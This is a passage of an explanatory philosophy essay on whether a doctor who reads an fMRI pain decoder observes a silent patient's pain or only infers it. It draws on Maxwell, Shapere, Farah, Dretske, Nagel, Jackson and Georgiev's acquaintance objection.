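# Can someone else's experience be observed by inference from brain activity?

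## The dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

Whether one person can observe another's experience is a question for both the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of science. An experience is a mental state that feels like something to be in, such as being in pain or hearing a violin. People learn about each other's experiences from words, faces and circumstances, and now also from brain imaging. Some hold that a good enough brain recording lets someone else observe the experience itself. Others hold that the observer only infers it, and that the inference makes sense only to someone who already knows what such an experience is like.

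### A patient, a scanner and a doctor

Suppose a patient with a severe brain injury is awake but cannot speak or move. The doctor wants to know whether the patient's broken hip hurts. A technician scans the patient's brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and runs the recording through a pain decoder, a statistical model that estimates pain from brain activity. The model returns "in pain". The doctor, who feels no pain, accepts the result and prescribes a painkiller. This case is imaginary, but researchers do build pain decoders.

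The scanner records radio signals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), brief magnetic pulses cause protons in the blood and other tissue to emit these signals, which fade at a different rate where the blood is rich in oxygen. Everything after that is calculation and inference. Algorithms estimate the oxygen level at each place in the brain. Blood just downstream from firing neurons carries noticeably more oxygen than blood near resting ones, so researchers can use the oxygen levels, with further assumptions about distances and timing, to estimate neural activity. The decoder then makes a different kind of inference, from neural activity to pain.

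The patient undergoes the pain, and it would hurt just as much with the scanner off. The doctor feels none of it, and a better scanner would not change that. Even a device that produced a matching pain in the doctor would give the doctor a separate pain, not the patient's. The philosopher A. J. Ayer made the same point about mind-reading in 1953, writing that in this respect "telepathy is no better than the telephone" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*).

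To infer pain from neural activity, the doctor needs a bridge principle, a statement that links a kind of brain activity or behaviour to a kind of experience. One example is "People whose brains show this pattern are in pain." In *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers explains why research needs such principles. If scientists had a "consciousness meter", they could measure a subject's consciousness directly while monitoring the brain, and note which processes go with which experiences. They have no such meter, and Chalmers thinks they cannot have one even in principle. So they start from what he calls "pre-experimental bridging principles", criteria for judging from the outside whether a physical system is conscious.

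The most familiar criterion of this sort is to believe what people say. A self-report is what a person says or signals about their own experience, such as "it hurts", a number on a scale from zero to ten, or a press on a button. *Neuroethics and the Problem of Other Minds* (Farah, 2008) describes patients with locked-in syndrome, who are fully aware but almost completely paralysed. Some of them answer questions by looking upward for "yes". The patient in the example cannot do even that, so the link between this patient's brain activity and pain has to come from other people who could say when they hurt. Farah thinks neuroscientists can work out which brain states go with which conscious states as long as they accept such reports, and adds that sceptics who refuse to accept them would have to get into the scanner themselves.

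### Two senses of "observe"

In the narrow sense, to observe something is to perceive it with the senses, without inferring it from something else. A hiker who finds a bear's track has observed evidence that a bear went by but has not, in this sense, observed the bear. Pessoa (2019) uses this example in *A Causal-Pluralist Metatheory of Observation* to illustrate the everyday use of the word.

Philosophers disagree about where the narrow sense stops. Most accept that an astronomer with a telescope observes the moons of Jupiter and that a doctor with a stethoscope observes a heartbeat. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science with an especially strict view, counted the moons as observable only because astronauts could see them from close up. He excluded anything microscopic because nobody can get into a position to see it with the naked eye. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,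 many philosophers find this too restrictive, but many of them are still reluctant to say that physicists observe a particle when they look at the track it left in a detector.

In the wide sense, observing something means gaining information about it through a reliable, understood chain of causes, which can include instruments and inference. The standard example is the detection of solar neutrinos, particles that leave the sun's interior and pass through almost everything in their way. Dudley Shapere argued in 1982 that physicists who detect these particles observe the sun's interior directly. His definition first requires that an appropriate receptor receive the information, and what qualifies depends on the state of physical knowledge at the time.

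Pessoa goes further and holds that an observer with a correct theory to guide the inference can observe any stage of the causal chain. Someone watching a lunar eclipse can observe the Moon, or the Earth's atmosphere, which gives the Moon its reddish light, or the Sun, which is the light's source. But Pessoa requires the chain to end in a conscious perceiver. On this view, a satellite that collects gamma-ray data and explodes before transmitting them has observed nothing, although other philosophers would call its recording an "impersonal" observation. This disagreement does not affect the hospital case, because the doctor reads the screen.

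In the narrow sense, the doctor in that case observes only a motionless patient and some words on a screen. The doctor does not observe the pain, but does not observe the patient's neurons or blood oxygen either, so the narrow sense alone does not separate experiences from the many other things that scientists reach only through instruments. In the wide sense, the doctor can also observe the neurons and the oxygen, if the chain is reliable and somebody understands it. Whether the doctor can observe the pain too depends on whether the bridge principle is one more link in the chain or something of a different sort.

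One option is to stop using the word "observation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends something close to this for fMRI. Observation was valued because it seemed more direct than inference, but a brain image takes so much statistical processing that "empirical data" may describe it better. Dropping the word would end the dispute over vocabulary, but it would not settle what the doctor has understood on reading "in pain". The useful terms for that question come from Bertrand Russell.

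### Acquaintance and description

Russell drew the distinction in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A person is acquainted with whatever they are directly aware of, without relying on inference or knowledge of truths. They know a thing by description when they know that exactly one thing fits a certain description, usually without being acquainted with the thing itself.

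The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* uses the example of the tallest living man. Almost anyone can know that he exists and is taller than they are without having met him or knowing who he is. They only need to understand "tallest", "living" and "man". But they don't need a description to pick out their own headache.

Russell's list of things we can know by acquaintance includes colours and sounds as they appear to the perceiver, remembered experiences, general ideas such as whiteness, and the contents of one's own mind, such as pleasure and pain. It does not include physical objects or other people's minds. Russell thought that we know even a table by description, as the object that causes certain appearances of colour, shape and hardness. In Russell's terms, then, the doctor knows both the patient's pain and the scanner only by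 description.

The patient is acquainted with the pain, which does not require having any thoughts about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being acquainted with a pain from knowing that one is in pain, which also requires a belief, and suggests that a fish or a worm might be capable of only the first. A patient too confused to think "I am in pain" could be in the same position. The doctor knows the pain as, say, "the state that goes with this pattern in this patient's brain".

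Russell thought description was important chiefly because it lets people know truths about things beyond their private experience. But he also held that a description must consist of elements with which the person using it is acquainted, or the words would be meaningless. He applied this requirement to minds, arguing that without acquaintance with our own, we could not imagine anyone else's, and so could never know that other people have them. Philosophers still argue over whether the distinction between acquaintance and description is sound and whether acquaintance has any special authority, but the disagreement about the doctor is easiest to state in these terms.

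### The two claims

Those who favour the wider use of "observe" say the doctor has observed the patient's pain, because a reliable and understood chain of causes connects the pain to the result on the screen. They add that physicists require nothing more to say they have observed a neutrino.

Critics hold that the doctor has inferred the pain rather than observed it. Georgiev argues in *Inner privacy of conscious experiences and quantum information* (2020) that the result means something to the doctor only because the doctor already knows what pain is like.

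The critics' argument, the acquaintance objection, combines a claim about the word "observed" with a claim about what it takes to understand pain. A person could accept either claim without the other. Someone could say that the doctor has observed the pain in the wide sense, but that a doctor who had never felt pain would not understand what they had observed. Someone else could refuse to call anything inferred "observed", including neutrinos, and still think that a doctor who had never felt pain could fully understand the word "pain".

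### How this differs from doubting other minds

Both sides can accept that the patient is in pain and that the doctor knows it. So their disagreement differs from scepticism about other minds, the much older doubt that anyone can know what other people think and feel, or know that they think and feel at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "thin" and "thick" versions of that doubt. Thin doubt is the everyday kind, which arises because people misread each other and a decoder can misread a brain. Thick doubt is about how anyone can rule out that all other people are automata with no inner life. The dispute about observation is separate from both. Even if the decoder had never made a mistake and everyone agreed that patients have minds, the two sides would still disagree about whether the doctor had observed the pain, and about what a doctor needs to understand the result.

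Their disagreement is closer to J. L. Austin's 1946 question of *how* we know that someone is angry, which he kept separate from whether we ever know it. Fred Dretske offered one answer by distinguishing seeing a thing from seeing that something is so. A person can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat. In the same way, Dretske thought, Sally can see that Tom is angry without seeing his anger, as long as Tom would not look angry to her unless he were. A critic could similarly say that the doctor learns from the screen that the patient is in pain without observing the pain.

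The acquaintance objection is also related to what philosophers call the conceptual problem of other minds, which is how anyone comes to have the idea of a feeling that is not their own. This problem concerns what the doctor's belief means, so making the doctor more certain of the belief would not solve it.

Georgiev combines the claim that inference does not amount to observation with the sceptical claim that science has no objective way to determine whether any other person is conscious. The acquaintance objection does not depend on the sceptical claim, because a critic can be sure that the patient is in pain and still deny that anyone but the patient has observed it.

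### What depends on the answer

Whether experience can be observed by inference from brain activity matters mainly for infants, unresponsive patients and animals, who cannot give a self-report. It matters little for an adult who can talk, because a doctor can ask. When there is no self-report, the issue is how strongly evidence from the brain can support conclusions about experience.

Behaviour is a poor guide in such cases. Farah cites a review of patients at one hospital in which almost half the diagnoses of persistent vegetative state, a condition of wakefulness without awareness, were wrong. Farah also describes a patient who met the criteria for a vegetative state but showed the same brain activity as healthy volunteers when asked to imagine playing tennis. Farah compares behaviour to an indicator light, which someone can disconnect or switch on by other means. Farah thinks brain activity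 should be better evidence because, on most current theories, a mental state either is a brain state or cannot change without a change in brain state. Farah grants that this advantage holds only once scientists know which brain states correspond to which mental states, and that for suffering they had only good working hypotheses.

If the doctor observes the pain much as a physicist observes a neutrino, then the evidence about a silent patient is weak only where the chain is weak, and better instruments and better-tested bridge principles can strengthen it. If the acquaintance objection is right, the evidence also depends on how closely the patient's state resembles something the observer has felt, and it is less informative when the resemblance is weaker. Farah's remarks on bats illustrate how the evidence might be more informative about some experiences than others. Bats share the basic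 physiology of pain with humans, so Farah is willing to infer that a bat with an injured toe is more like a person with an injured toe and no pain relief than like one who has had morphine. But Farah thinks neuroscience gets us no closer to knowing what it is like to navigate by echolocation, for which the human brain has no obvious counterpart.

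## The case for counting an inferred experience as observed

In science, people now say they observe many things that earlier generations could only guess at, such as microbes and the inside of the Sun. If these count as observed in a wide sense of the word, a silent patient's pain, inferred from brain activity, might count too.

### From a windowpane to a microscope

In *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), the philosopher Grover Maxwell argued that the things scientific theories describe are as real as tables. He imagined a scientist called Jones, who lived before microscopes and guessed that tiny "crobes" carried disease from one person to another. Jones persuaded people to disinfect whatever the sick had touched, and within ten years the death rate fell by 40 per cent. Philosophers objected that crobes were unobservable in principle, since Jones's own theory implied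 they were too small to see. Then someone built a microscope and saw the crobes through it. A few philosophers still objected that a microscope shows only a shadow or an image.

Some people held that seeing something through an instrument is inferring it, not observing it. Maxwell answered them with a series of cases that runs from looking through a vacuum to looking through a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong one. If glass turned seeing into inferring, a person indoors could only infer that it was raining, and would have to raise the window to observe it. No later step seems to be where observation stops, either. People do draw a line when they need one, but where they draw it depends on their purpose.

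Maxwell extended the argument to electrons, which physics describes as unobservable. He imagined that physicists discovered particles that barely disturb an electron, and that a drug gave people a new sense that responded to those particles. People could then perceive where an electron was. Maxwell thought this wildly improbable but saw no contradiction in it. He concluded that the line between observable and unobservable depends on human bodies, current knowledge and the available instruments.

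Maxwell proposed replacing a fixed class of observable things with the "quickly decidable sentence", a term he took from Paul Feyerabend. A reliable and reasonably sophisticated speaker can very quickly accept or reject such a sentence about a present situation. "The kettle is boiling" is one example. "This patient is in pain" could be another for a nurse beside someone with a fresh burn, and perhaps for a doctor using a reliable scanner.

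Maxwell applied the idea to minds in a footnote. He wrote that sensations are theoretical entities in a language built around things that everyone can observe, and he meant that they are real states, not just patterns of behaviour. On this view, the patient's pain has roughly the same status as Jones's crobes had before the microscope.

But the comparison has a weakness, because every instrument in Maxwell's series shows what the object looks like. McGinn points out in *Seeing Sensations* that a microscope can show C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers traditionally pair with pain, but that no microscope shows the pain. So pain does not lie further along the same series. The electron example avoids this difficulty because the new sense need not be visual, but it still gives people a new way of perceiving, and the doctor has none. Maxwell was also arguing about what exists, so his argument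 answers someone who calls the patient's pain a convenient fiction, and neither side in this dispute does.

### Van Fraassen's line

Bas van Fraassen replied to Maxwell that the line between observable and unobservable might have no bearing on what exists and still matter for what people are entitled to believe. For him "observation is perception", which humans can do without instruments, and everything else is detection. Ahmed (2025) sets out this exchange in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction* and sides mostly with Maxwell.

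On van Fraassen's view, the doctor detects the patient's pain but does not observe it, because nobody can travel to a place where they could see another person's pain, as astronauts could to see Jupiter's moons. By this standard the patient's neurons are also detected rather than observed, so the standard does not exclude pain alone.

Ahmed also reports an objection to van Fraassen by the philosopher Paul Churchland. Van Fraassen counts a planet in a distant galaxy as observable but not an electron, although the planet is too far away to see and the electron is too small. Churchland replied that beliefs about either go beyond the evidence in the same way. The fact that somebody could in principle visit the planet doesn't make today's inference safer. If the complaint about the doctor is only that the doctor relies on inference, it applies to the planet too.

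### The centre of the Sun

In *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy*, Shapere (1982) separated observation from perception altogether, basing his account on the solar neutrino experiment. Fusion in the Sun's core releases neutrinos that reach the Earth in a little over eight minutes. The energy that eventually escapes as sunlight interacts so many times on its way out that the light carries information mainly about the surface. Shapere therefore counted neutrinos as a direct means of observing the core and light as only an indirect one.

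His definition requires that an appropriate receptor receive information, and that the information travel to it from the object without interference. An observation therefore has a source, a transmitter and a receptor. In the solar case, these are the sun's core, the neutrinos and an underground tank of chlorine-rich cleaning fluid, in which a neutrino occasionally turns a chlorine atom into radioactive argon.

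Physicists need background theory for all three. They need to know which particles fusion emits, how they travel and what they do to chlorine. Someone without that knowledge would find a few atoms of argon in a tank and learn nothing about the Sun. Shapere did not regard this dependence as a defect, because he thought science uses what it has already learned to extend what it can observe.

Shapere answered the objection that so much calculation amounts to inference by separating two meanings of "inference". In the logician's sense, anyone who calculates is inferring, but he thought that in the sense that matters for knowledge, a conclusion is inferential only when there is a specific reason to doubt it. On this view, a physicist with good grounds for trusting every step is observing, however long the calculation. Supporters of the wide sense can give the same answer to a critic who objects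 that the doctor "only inferred" the pain, provided nobody has a specific reason to doubt the decoder.

Physicists' usage is less uniform than this suggests. *Observation and Growth in Scientific Knowledge* compares how several of them wrote about gravity waves before anyone had detected one. It describes Davies as usually preferring the word "detection", while Gerald Feinberg wrote freely of "observation" and headed a section "Seeing Gravity".

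### Direct does not mean better justified

Shapere's definition has problems of its own. Linden (1992), in *Shapere on Observation*, noticed that the definition allows no interference at all, although the examples behind it involve only probabilities. A neutrino from the core, for instance, will very probably arrive unaltered, but this isn't certain. Linden thought only one feature of the examples could support a better definition, and that feature, how much the information changes along the way, is a matter of degree. Even with this repair, Linden argued, something could satisfy the definition without anyone having observed it.

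Ahmed questions why anyone should want the word "direct". Scientists often use it to suggest that a result is more trustworthy, but the history of instruments gives little support to that idea. People first trusted thermoscopes, the forerunners of thermometers, because the readings agreed with how warm things felt. Later they trusted the instruments enough to use them to correct their own sense of warmth, although reading a thermometer is the less direct method.

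Galileo's work on the Moon shows that direct observation can also depend on inference. Light from the lunar mountains reached his telescope without interference, so by Shapere's definition he observed them directly. But to infer mountains from bright and dark patches, he had to assume that the Moon reflects sunlight much as the Earth does. Many of his contemporaries doubted him because they did not share his assumptions.

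Ahmed adds that confidence comes in degrees, unlike directness as Shapere uses the word. If physicists became as confident in what they learn about the sun's core from sunlight as in what they learn from neutrinos, Shapere would have to call the sunlight direct too, despite the interference.

In the hospital case, this argument implies that the doctor's evidence is not poor merely because it is indirect. It also implies that calling the experience "observed" would not make the evidence any better, since its strength depends on how reliable each step is.

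### The scan, part by part

Shapere's three parts are still a useful checklist for finding the weak steps, even without his demand for zero interference. The table compares the two cases.

| | Centre of the Sun | Patient's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The core, where fusion takes place | The pain, or the neural activity that goes with it |
| Transmitter | Neutrinos | Changes in blood oxygen, then radio signals |
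| Receptor | A tank of fluid underground | The scanner |
| Theory the observer needs | Fusion, neutrinos, the chemistry of the tank | Magnetic resonance, blood flow and a bridge principle |

The receptor is the least problematic part of the chain. Engineers know how a scanner picks up radio signals and can test it on objects with known properties. Everything after that, including the decoder, is processing, which Shapere did not count as interference because scientists control it. That reasoning holds only if they do control it. Ahmed imagines a future artificial intelligence that carries out a whole observation by itself, and asks how anyone could establish that it was reliable if its workings were opaque. A pain decoder that nobody understood would raise the same question on a smaller scale, and the wide sense of observation requires that somebody understand the chain.

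The transmitter fits less well. Neutrinos come from the core itself, but the scanner's radio signals come from blood and tissue, not from neurons. *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?* (Roskies, 2007) describes how loosely these signals are connected to neural activity. The signal changes three to five seconds after the neural activity, so a mental task is often over before the change appears. When Roskies wrote, scientists understood the links between neural activity, metabolism and blood flow only in general terms and had no single accepted quantitative model of them.

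Different events in the brain can also produce the same reading. Neurons that excite their neighbours and neurons that inhibit them both use energy, and both raise the signal. A large change in a few neurons may look like a small change in many. A vein can carry the signal away from where the activity occurred. The scan is therefore more like sunlight than like neutrinos. If we observe anything directly with it, in Shapere's sense, it is probably the radio signals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests.

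Physics has a closer parallel than the neutrinos. In 1981 two astronomers used radio waves to show that a pair of orbiting stars was losing energy, which was evidence that they were giving off gravitational waves. In 2016 the LIGO and Virgo teams announced that such waves had acted on their detectors, and called this the first direct detection. Ahmed discusses a defence of that label by the philosopher Jamee Elder, who stresses that researchers can test and adjust a detector on Earth but cannot do anything to a pair of stars. The brain scan resembles the 1981 result, because in both cases the equipment picks up a response, in the stars or in the patient's blood, to something it does not pick up itself. Doctors can learn about neurons indirectly, as physicists could about gravitational waves.

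Roskies is similarly measured about fMRI. It reliably indicates where brain activity has risen, within the limits of its resolution, but Roskies worries that non-specialists take brain images for photographs. A photograph of a dog shares some of the dog's visible properties, such as its outline, and most people can tell from the picture alone what it shows. Neural activity has no visible properties for an image to share. The glowing patches on a brain image usually show the activity during the task being studied minus the activity during a comparison task, so a different comparison task can yield a very different picture from the same recording. Researchers also average many scans, sometimes from different people and digitally warped to a common brain shape, and then choose a statistical test to decide which differences count.

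The finished picture shows none of these choices, which is why Roskies calls such images "belief-opaque". The words "in pain" on the doctor's screen are even less informative about them. Somebody has to know which conditions the decoder learned to tell apart. If its makers only compared painful heat with gentle warmth, it may have learned to recognise anything intense or alarming, not just pain.

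### From brain activity to pain

The parallel is weakest at the source. Solar physicists have a theory of why the core emits neutrinos. The doctor has a bridge principle that a certain pattern of neural activity goes with pain, but no comparable theory of why it should.

Neuroscientists call the doctor's last step a reverse inference because it runs from brain activity to a mental state. A forward inference runs from the task a person is performing to the function of the brain areas that become active. In *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology*, Roskies (2025) argues that critics have been too hard on reverse inference and too easy on forward inference. Both depend on what Roskies calls cognitive ontology, roughly the question of which mental categories researchers should try to match to the brain. If "pain" covers several different states, a decoder could be accurate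 about one of them and wrong about the rest.

The most direct argument for trusting the last step comes from Farah, who compares it with the way people ordinarily judge each other. When I stub my toe, I feel pain and say "ouch", so when Joe stubs his toe and says "ouch", I conclude that he feels pain too. But Joe may be acting. Farah then replaces the "ouch" with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), part of the brain's pain network. If this activity were just another effect of pain, Joe might still not be in pain, because something else could have caused it. Farah denies that it is an effect. On the views of mind and brain that Farah considers, the activity either is the pain or cannot occur without it, so an observer can be as sure of Joe's pain as of his ACC activity.

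This argument depends on that assumption. A dualist who thinks that pains are separate from brain events, and only tend to accompany them, would treat activity in the ACC as just one more indicator of pain. Even someone who accepts the assumption gets less from it than Farah's comparison suggests. Its weaker version, supervenience, rules out a mental difference between two events that are alike in *every* physical respect, but an fMRI scan records only one physical respect, and coarsely. Farah acknowledges that any single measure of the brain may leave out something important.

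Some of Farah's own evidence shows how this could matter. Patients on morphine often say that they still feel the pain but mind it less, and the drug acts on the brain's pain response mainly in the ACC. The ACC also becomes active in people who are not in pain but are empathising intensely with someone who is. Farah concludes that ACC activity reflects suffering rather than bare physical pain. That may be right, but a doctor wincing at a patient's broken hip might then show the same activity as the patient, and a decoder that relied on the ACC alone could classify the doctor as being in pain.

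Farah's case for preferring brain activity to behaviour still holds. Paralysis can stop someone in pain from crying out, but it cannot separate the pain from the brain if the pain is a state of the brain. The remaining doubt is which brain activity to look for.

The assumption also affects whether the bridge principle is one more link in the causal chain. If pain is identical to a certain kind of neural activity, there is no extra link, because a chain that leads back to the activity has already reached the pain. The doctor uses the bridge principle only to identify what the chain has reached, much as a child might learn from an astronomer that the bright dot near the horizon is Venus. If pain is instead something that accompanies the activity, the chain may stop at the neurons. The doctor then has to infer the pain from the activity, using a principle that describes no signal or mechanism.

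### Reporting brain states without conscious inference

Paul Churchland defended the first possibility, and with it the idea that people could learn to observe brain states much as they observe colours. *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (Churchland, 1985) begins with examples of trained perception. A child hears a symphony as a single voice, but forty years later, when conducting the same piece, hears separate chords supporting a melody. An experienced astronomer who once saw the night sky as a speckled black dome now sees planets, yellow dwarfs and red giants at different distances. Both have learned a set of concepts so well that they apply them as they listen or look, without reasoning step by step.

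Churchland thought the concepts of physics could work in the same way. The temperature of a gas is the average energy of motion of its molecules. Someone who can tell by feel that a room is at about 70°F could therefore learn to report that its molecules have an average energy of about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, because their skin already responds to that energy.

Churchland then applied the argument to introspection. If sensations are brain states, people have always been introspecting their brains without knowing it. With a complete neuroscience and enough practice, they might report the firing rate of a group of neurons as readily as a musician names a chord. He expected this to feel exactly like ordinary introspection, because only the descriptions of the states would change.

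Thomas Nagel objected that people can know their mental states by introspection but cannot know their brain states that way, so the two must be different. Churchland replied that the same reasoning would "prove" that temperature is not molecular energy, because people can feel temperature but not molecular energy. If sensations are brain states, then the premise that nobody can introspect a brain state is false, so Nagel cannot assume it without assuming his conclusion.

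The argument is mainly about a person's own brain, so it fits the patient better than the doctor, but its point about training applies to the doctor too. A doctor who had read thousands of scans might look at a recording and say "that hurts" without any sense of inferring it, and the sentence would then be quickly decidable in Maxwell's sense. This weakens the objection that observation has to *feel* immediate, but it does little to show that the doctor is right. Practice can make people just as fluent with a bad decoder, which is why Maxwell's definition requires the speaker to be reliable as well as quick.

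Churchland's argument also depends on what neuroscience finds. He thought neuroscience would justify equating sensations with brain states only if it could reproduce most of what everyday psychology gets right, and he called whether it can do so an empirical question. Elsewhere he had argued that everyday mental categories may need to be heavily revised or even abandoned. In that case, someone using the scanner would be observing something real in the patient, but "pain" might be a poor name for it.

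### Seeing a pain and seeing that someone is in pain

Fred Dretske's distinction between seeing a thing and seeing that something is so helps clarify how much of this the doctor can claim. In *Perception and other minds*, Dretske (1973) started from ordinary remarks, such as when people say they can see that children are playing in the street or that a friend is depressed. He argued that if human beings are conscious, then seeing that there are people on a bus is one way of knowing that other conscious beings exist. In his view, philosophers miss this because they confuse what is visible with what is knowable. They notice that nobody can see a man's pain and conclude that nobody can see that he is in pain.

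Someone can also observe a thing without recognising it. A child who takes Venus for an aeroplane has seen Venus without seeing that it is Venus. Likewise, if pain is a kind of neural activity, a technician who recorded that activity while looking for something else would have observed a pain, in the wide sense, without knowing it.

With a reliable decoder, the doctor can observe, in the wide sense, *that* the patient is in pain, as long as the screen would not have shown "in pain" if the patient were not. This is the knowledge Dretske had in mind, and the doctor has it whether pain is a brain state or only reliably accompanies one. Whether the doctor has also observed the pain itself depends on whether the pain is part of the physical chain that ends at the screen. If pain is neural activity, it is part of that chain, but the doctor has to assume that pain is neural activity, because the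 recording would look the same if pain only accompanied it.

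## The objection that the inference presupposes knowing what pain is like

Critics would say that the doctor needs to know what pain is like, and that no instrument can supply this knowledge. They would say this even if pain is neural activity, the decoder makes no mistakes, and the doctor understands every step between the patient's brain and the screen. Georgiev makes this point as part of a wider case that nobody can observe another person's experiences or describe in words what their own feel like.

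### A deaf observer at a concert

Georgiev imagines a person born deaf who uses a device that shows the activity of neurons in the brain of someone listening to a concert. From the electrical impulses, the deaf observer may correctly deduce that the listener is hearing musical instruments. But Georgiev thinks the observer could not imagine what hearing them is like, and so would mean something quite different from what a hearing person means by "someone is experiencing sounds".

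His next example is a bat, which finds its way by sonar. Georgiev accepts that a scientist who has recorded a bat's brain could define this as observing "the bat's sonar experience". The phrase identifies whose experience it is, but if sonar felt completely different to the bat, the scientist would still use the same phrase and not notice the difference.

Georgiev then considers the proposal to call an experience observable whenever someone can deduce it from the data. An observer who feels no pain might deduce from electrical impulses that another person is in pain. He objects that this deduction works only for an observer who already knows what pain is like. For anyone else, "pain" would be either a label without meaning or shorthand for the impulses. The argument can be set out in six steps:

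1. An observer who does not know what pain is like can use the word "pain" only as an empty label or as shorthand for the recorded impulses.
2. Used in either way, the conclusion "this person is in pain" does not tell the observer what the person is undergoing.
3. So an observer who understands that conclusion must know what pain is like.
4. Neither brain recordings nor other people's words can supply this knowledge, so the observer must have had it before making the inference.
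5. An inference that depends on such prior knowledge is not an observation.
6. So inferring someone's pain from their brain activity is not observing it.

Georgiev does not state the fifth step, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

He supports the fourth with everyday examples. If words could convey what colours look like, describing colours could cure colour blindness. Tests for colour blindness show which colours a person confuses, but not how those colours look to them. Words can warn a blind person about an obstacle because the person knows obstacles by touch, but the warning does not make the person see it.

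Georgiev also describes an imaginary world in which experiences are visible. Someone there who looked in a mirror while picturing a red rose would see the rose. In the actual world, someone who looked in a mirror with part of their skull removed would see their brain. Looking in a mirror would be dull in the imaginary world, because people already know what they are experiencing, but they could learn what anyone else was experiencing by looking at them. Georgiev adds that if everyone observed somebody and was observed by somebody, in one connected network, they would all form a single mind.

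### What the argument takes from Nagel

The bat example comes from Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*. Most bats perceive the world by making high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes, from which they can discern the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of nearby things. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat. He could try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic, but he would learn only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat.

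Nagel thought people could form a "schematic" idea of a bat's experience. They can suppose that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger, and that sonar lets bats perceive what lies ahead in three dimensions. But they cannot conceive the specific character of these experiences. Brain science does not obviously help, and Nagel asked how a physiologist studying his brain could be observing his mental processes from another point of view. Georgiev's deaf observer is in much the same position as this physiologist.

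Nagel's conclusion, however, is narrower than Georgiev's. Nagel wrote that he was not talking about the supposed privacy of experience, because many individuals can share the same type of point of view. In his view, one person can know what another's experience is like if they are similar enough. He thought that he could not know what experience is like for someone deaf and blind from birth, and that they presumably could not know what his is like.

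Nagel also treated understanding as a matter of degree. Some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to roughly imagine a bat's sonar. By the same reasoning, a doctor who has broken an arm could understand a good deal about how a patient's broken hip feels. Nagel therefore supports what Georgiev says about the deaf observer, but not the claim that nobody can observe anyone else's pain.

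### What it takes from Mary

The other source is a thought experiment about a scientist called Mary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* notes that C. D. Broad had arguably already used the idea behind it in 1925 against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical facts.

*Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson, 1982) begins with an imaginary man, Fred, who sees one more colour than anyone else. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups, and if someone shuffles them while he is blindfolded, he sorts them into the same groups once the blindfold is off. The two colours look as different to him as yellow and blue. Researchers could learn everything physical about Fred's eyes and brain without finding out what the extra colour is like. Jackson thought that if surgeons could transplant Fred's visual system into other people, everyone would be excited to find out at last.

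Jackson made the same point about ordinary colours with the example of Mary, who investigates the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She learns everything physical about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. When she leaves the room, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that her earlier knowledge was incomplete, although it included all the physical facts, and that physicalism is therefore false.

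Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, made clear that the knowledge Mary lacked was about other people. Nobody could have expected her to know facts about her own experience of red, because she had not had one. But other people had been seeing red all along, and their experiences had a feature that was obvious to them and hidden from her. On seeing her first tomato, she would realise how poor her idea of their mental lives had been. Jackson stated the argument in three steps:

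1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. She does not know everything there is to know about them, because she learns something about them on her release.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physicalist account leaves out.

Mary is like a doctor with perfect instruments. Georgiev uses her case to support his claim that words cannot convey what an experience is like. He argues that if Mary's memory of red could be written down as a string of ones and zeros, it could have been in one of the books she studied. He rejects Jackson's conclusion about physicalism, and Jackson himself later decided, in *Postscript on Qualia*, that the argument fails. Other critics say that Mary gains only a new ability, or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. The acquaintance objection requires only that the books and recordings did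 not give her everything she needed to understand what other people were experiencing.

### Three meanings of "presupposes"

Georgiev says that the deduction presupposes knowing what pain is like. He could mean that we need this knowledge to learn which brain activity goes with pain, to be justified in believing that someone else is in pain, or to understand the word "pain". Each of these claims has different consequences.

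The objection could mean that someone must know what pain is like for a decoder to be developed, but not for it to be used. The people whose self-reports went into the decoder need not be the ones who use it. A deaf scientist could ask hearing volunteers to press a button whenever they heard a sound, then look for the brain activity that accompanied the presses. On this reading, a society in which nobody had ever felt pain could not develop a pain decoder, but a doctor who had never felt pain could still use ours. Similarly, someone with no feeling in their skin can read a thermometer, although people first had to check such instruments against felt warmth. Read this way, the objection gives no reason to deny that the doctor observes the pain.

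Philosophers were arguing about how to justify belief in other minds long before brain scans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill reasoned from his own case to other people's feelings, much as Farah does with Joe's stubbed toe. Alec Hyslop defends a version of this argument. His own case suggests that his bodily states cause his mental states, and since like causes have like effects, similar bodily states in others should cause similar mental states. Hyslop thinks any justification for believing in other minds has to start from one's own case. Robert Pargetter disagrees. He thinks the belief is reasonable for the same reason as a scientist's belief in electrons, which is that it best explains what people observe. Andrew Melnyk thinks behaviour alone is not enough evidence for that explanation, and that people also need to draw on what they know from their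 own case.

If Hyslop is right, a doctor who had never felt pain would lack the usual justification for believing that a patient was in pain. But the doctor would lack it even if the patient were screaming, so the problem would affect all knowledge of other people's pain, not just knowledge from a scanner. It would also concern whether the doctor knows that the patient is in pain, which both sides can take for granted. Georgiev's example also counts against this reading, because he allows that the deaf observer can deduce that the listener is hearing music.

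The remaining issue is understanding, which Georgiev's choice between an empty label and shorthand is about. Nagel had the same concern. He wrote in a footnote that people must take up a bat's point of view, at least roughly, even to form a conception of what it is like to be a bat. He distinguished this point from the claim that people cannot know what it is like.

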